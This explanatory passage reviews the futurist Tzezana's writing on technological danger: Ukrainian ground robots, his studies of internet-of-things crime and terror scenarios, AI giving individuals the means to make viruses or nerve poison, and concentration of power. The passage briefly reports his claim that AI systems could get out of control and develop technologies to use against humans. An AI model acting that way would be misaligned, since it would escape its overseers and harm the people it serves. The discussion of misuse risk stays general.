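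Robot use has grown since then, but today's robots are far less autonomous than those in this scenario. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Ukraine's all-robot land attack captures Russian position in historic first* (2026) reported President Zelensky's announcement that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that people still operate the ground robots remotely. Ukraine has used them extensively to evacuate the wounded, carry supplies and lay or clear mines. The robots protect their operators but do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs.

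Tzezana ended the article by asking whether people could control such robots and limit their use, and wrote that he was "very afraid" of finding out. Wars that factories prolong for years could be catastrophic, but he did not suggest they would end humanity.

### Crime, terrorism and home-made weapons

Tzezana studied deliberate misuse of technology well before ChatGPT. *Scenarios for crime and terrorist attacks using the internet of things* (2016) and *High-probability and wild-card scenarios for future crimes and terror attacks* (2017) concern the internet of things, the network of everyday objects with sensors and internet connections. For the 2017 paper, he recruited 50 experts through Wikistrat, a commercial forecasting platform where he was a senior analyst. The experts proposed components of possible attacks, ranked them by importance and developed scenarios together.

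The method, general morphological analysis, breaks a problem into parts, in this case methods, motives and targets, and examines how they combine. Ten of each would give 1,000 combinations, including some that nobody would have thought of directly. This helps a police force see what it has overlooked, but it does not measure how likely an attack is, and it can only combine components the experts have suggested.

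The research covered both likely and unlikely scenarios with "dramatic impact". A related Tel Aviv University project, *Crime and IoT*, deals with burglary, fraud and identity theft. It was intended to provide advice to regulators, with the Israeli police as a partner. Most of these crimes are disruptive. The attacks in the unlikely scenarios could be worse, but Tzezana did not present them as existential risks.

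His later articles apply the same concern to AI. In December 2022 he warned that children who could design a useful protein would also be able to make nerve poison. In the fusion article of March 2024 he wrote that every child would soon have an AI that could explain how to assemble deadly viruses, every doctoral student would learn how to build atomic bombs, and any "mad genius" could put an automated laboratory in the basement. He also wrote that AI systems could get out of control, develop technologies against humans and use them on their own.

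Tzezana called these dangers "very real" and said that a direct path led to them, but he did not describe it. Some of the dangers are more plausible than others. Building an atomic bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium as well as instructions, and governments guard those materials closely. The materials for biological work are easier to get, so expert advice could make more of a difference. A home-made epidemic would be catastrophic. Machines that turned technology against humanity could be an existential risk, but Tzezana did not say whether he expected people to survive.

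He reassured readers that although there are always dangers, "the successes will serve us all". This is weak reassurance about rare but very large harms. If a billion people had such an AI and only one in ten million wanted to start an epidemic, there would be 100 people to stop. If the epidemic were severe enough, cures and cheap energy would not make up for failing to stop one of them. His optimism therefore also depends on defences improving at least as fast as the means of attack.

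### Wealth, government and technology

In these examples, AI is dangerous because it gives individuals too much power. Tzezana has also worried that a few people will have too much power, and he told his audience in Jerusalem to fear those who control AI. This is the subject of his book *Rulers of the Future*. VIAF gives its English subtitle as "Leviathans, sharks and the hope for change". The Hebrew subtitle begins with *hon-shilton*, literally "capital-government", an Israeli expression for close ties between the rich and those in power, followed by "technology" and "hope". Leviathan is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state, so the subtitles suggest that the book is about how governments and the wealthy use technology, and how that might change.

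It is unclear how the book argues this, or whether it treats AI as different from earlier technologies. Tzezana is not known to have called concentrated power catastrophic or existential. It could be existential under Bostrom's definition if a government used AI to make its rule permanent, since permanent tyranny could destroy humanity's potential without killing everyone. Tzezana has also written about power on a smaller scale. According to Hayadan's *futurology* page, in May 2024 he discussed employers who use AI to interview applicants and monitor staff, and asked whether this was good.

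Measures against one of these dangers can make the other worse. If governments allow only a few companies to run AI that can design viruses, they keep it away from lone individuals who might misuse it, but give those companies more power. Letting everyone use it spreads power more widely, but also enables more people to start an epidemic. Tzezana has warned about both dangers, but he is not known to have said how he would balance them.
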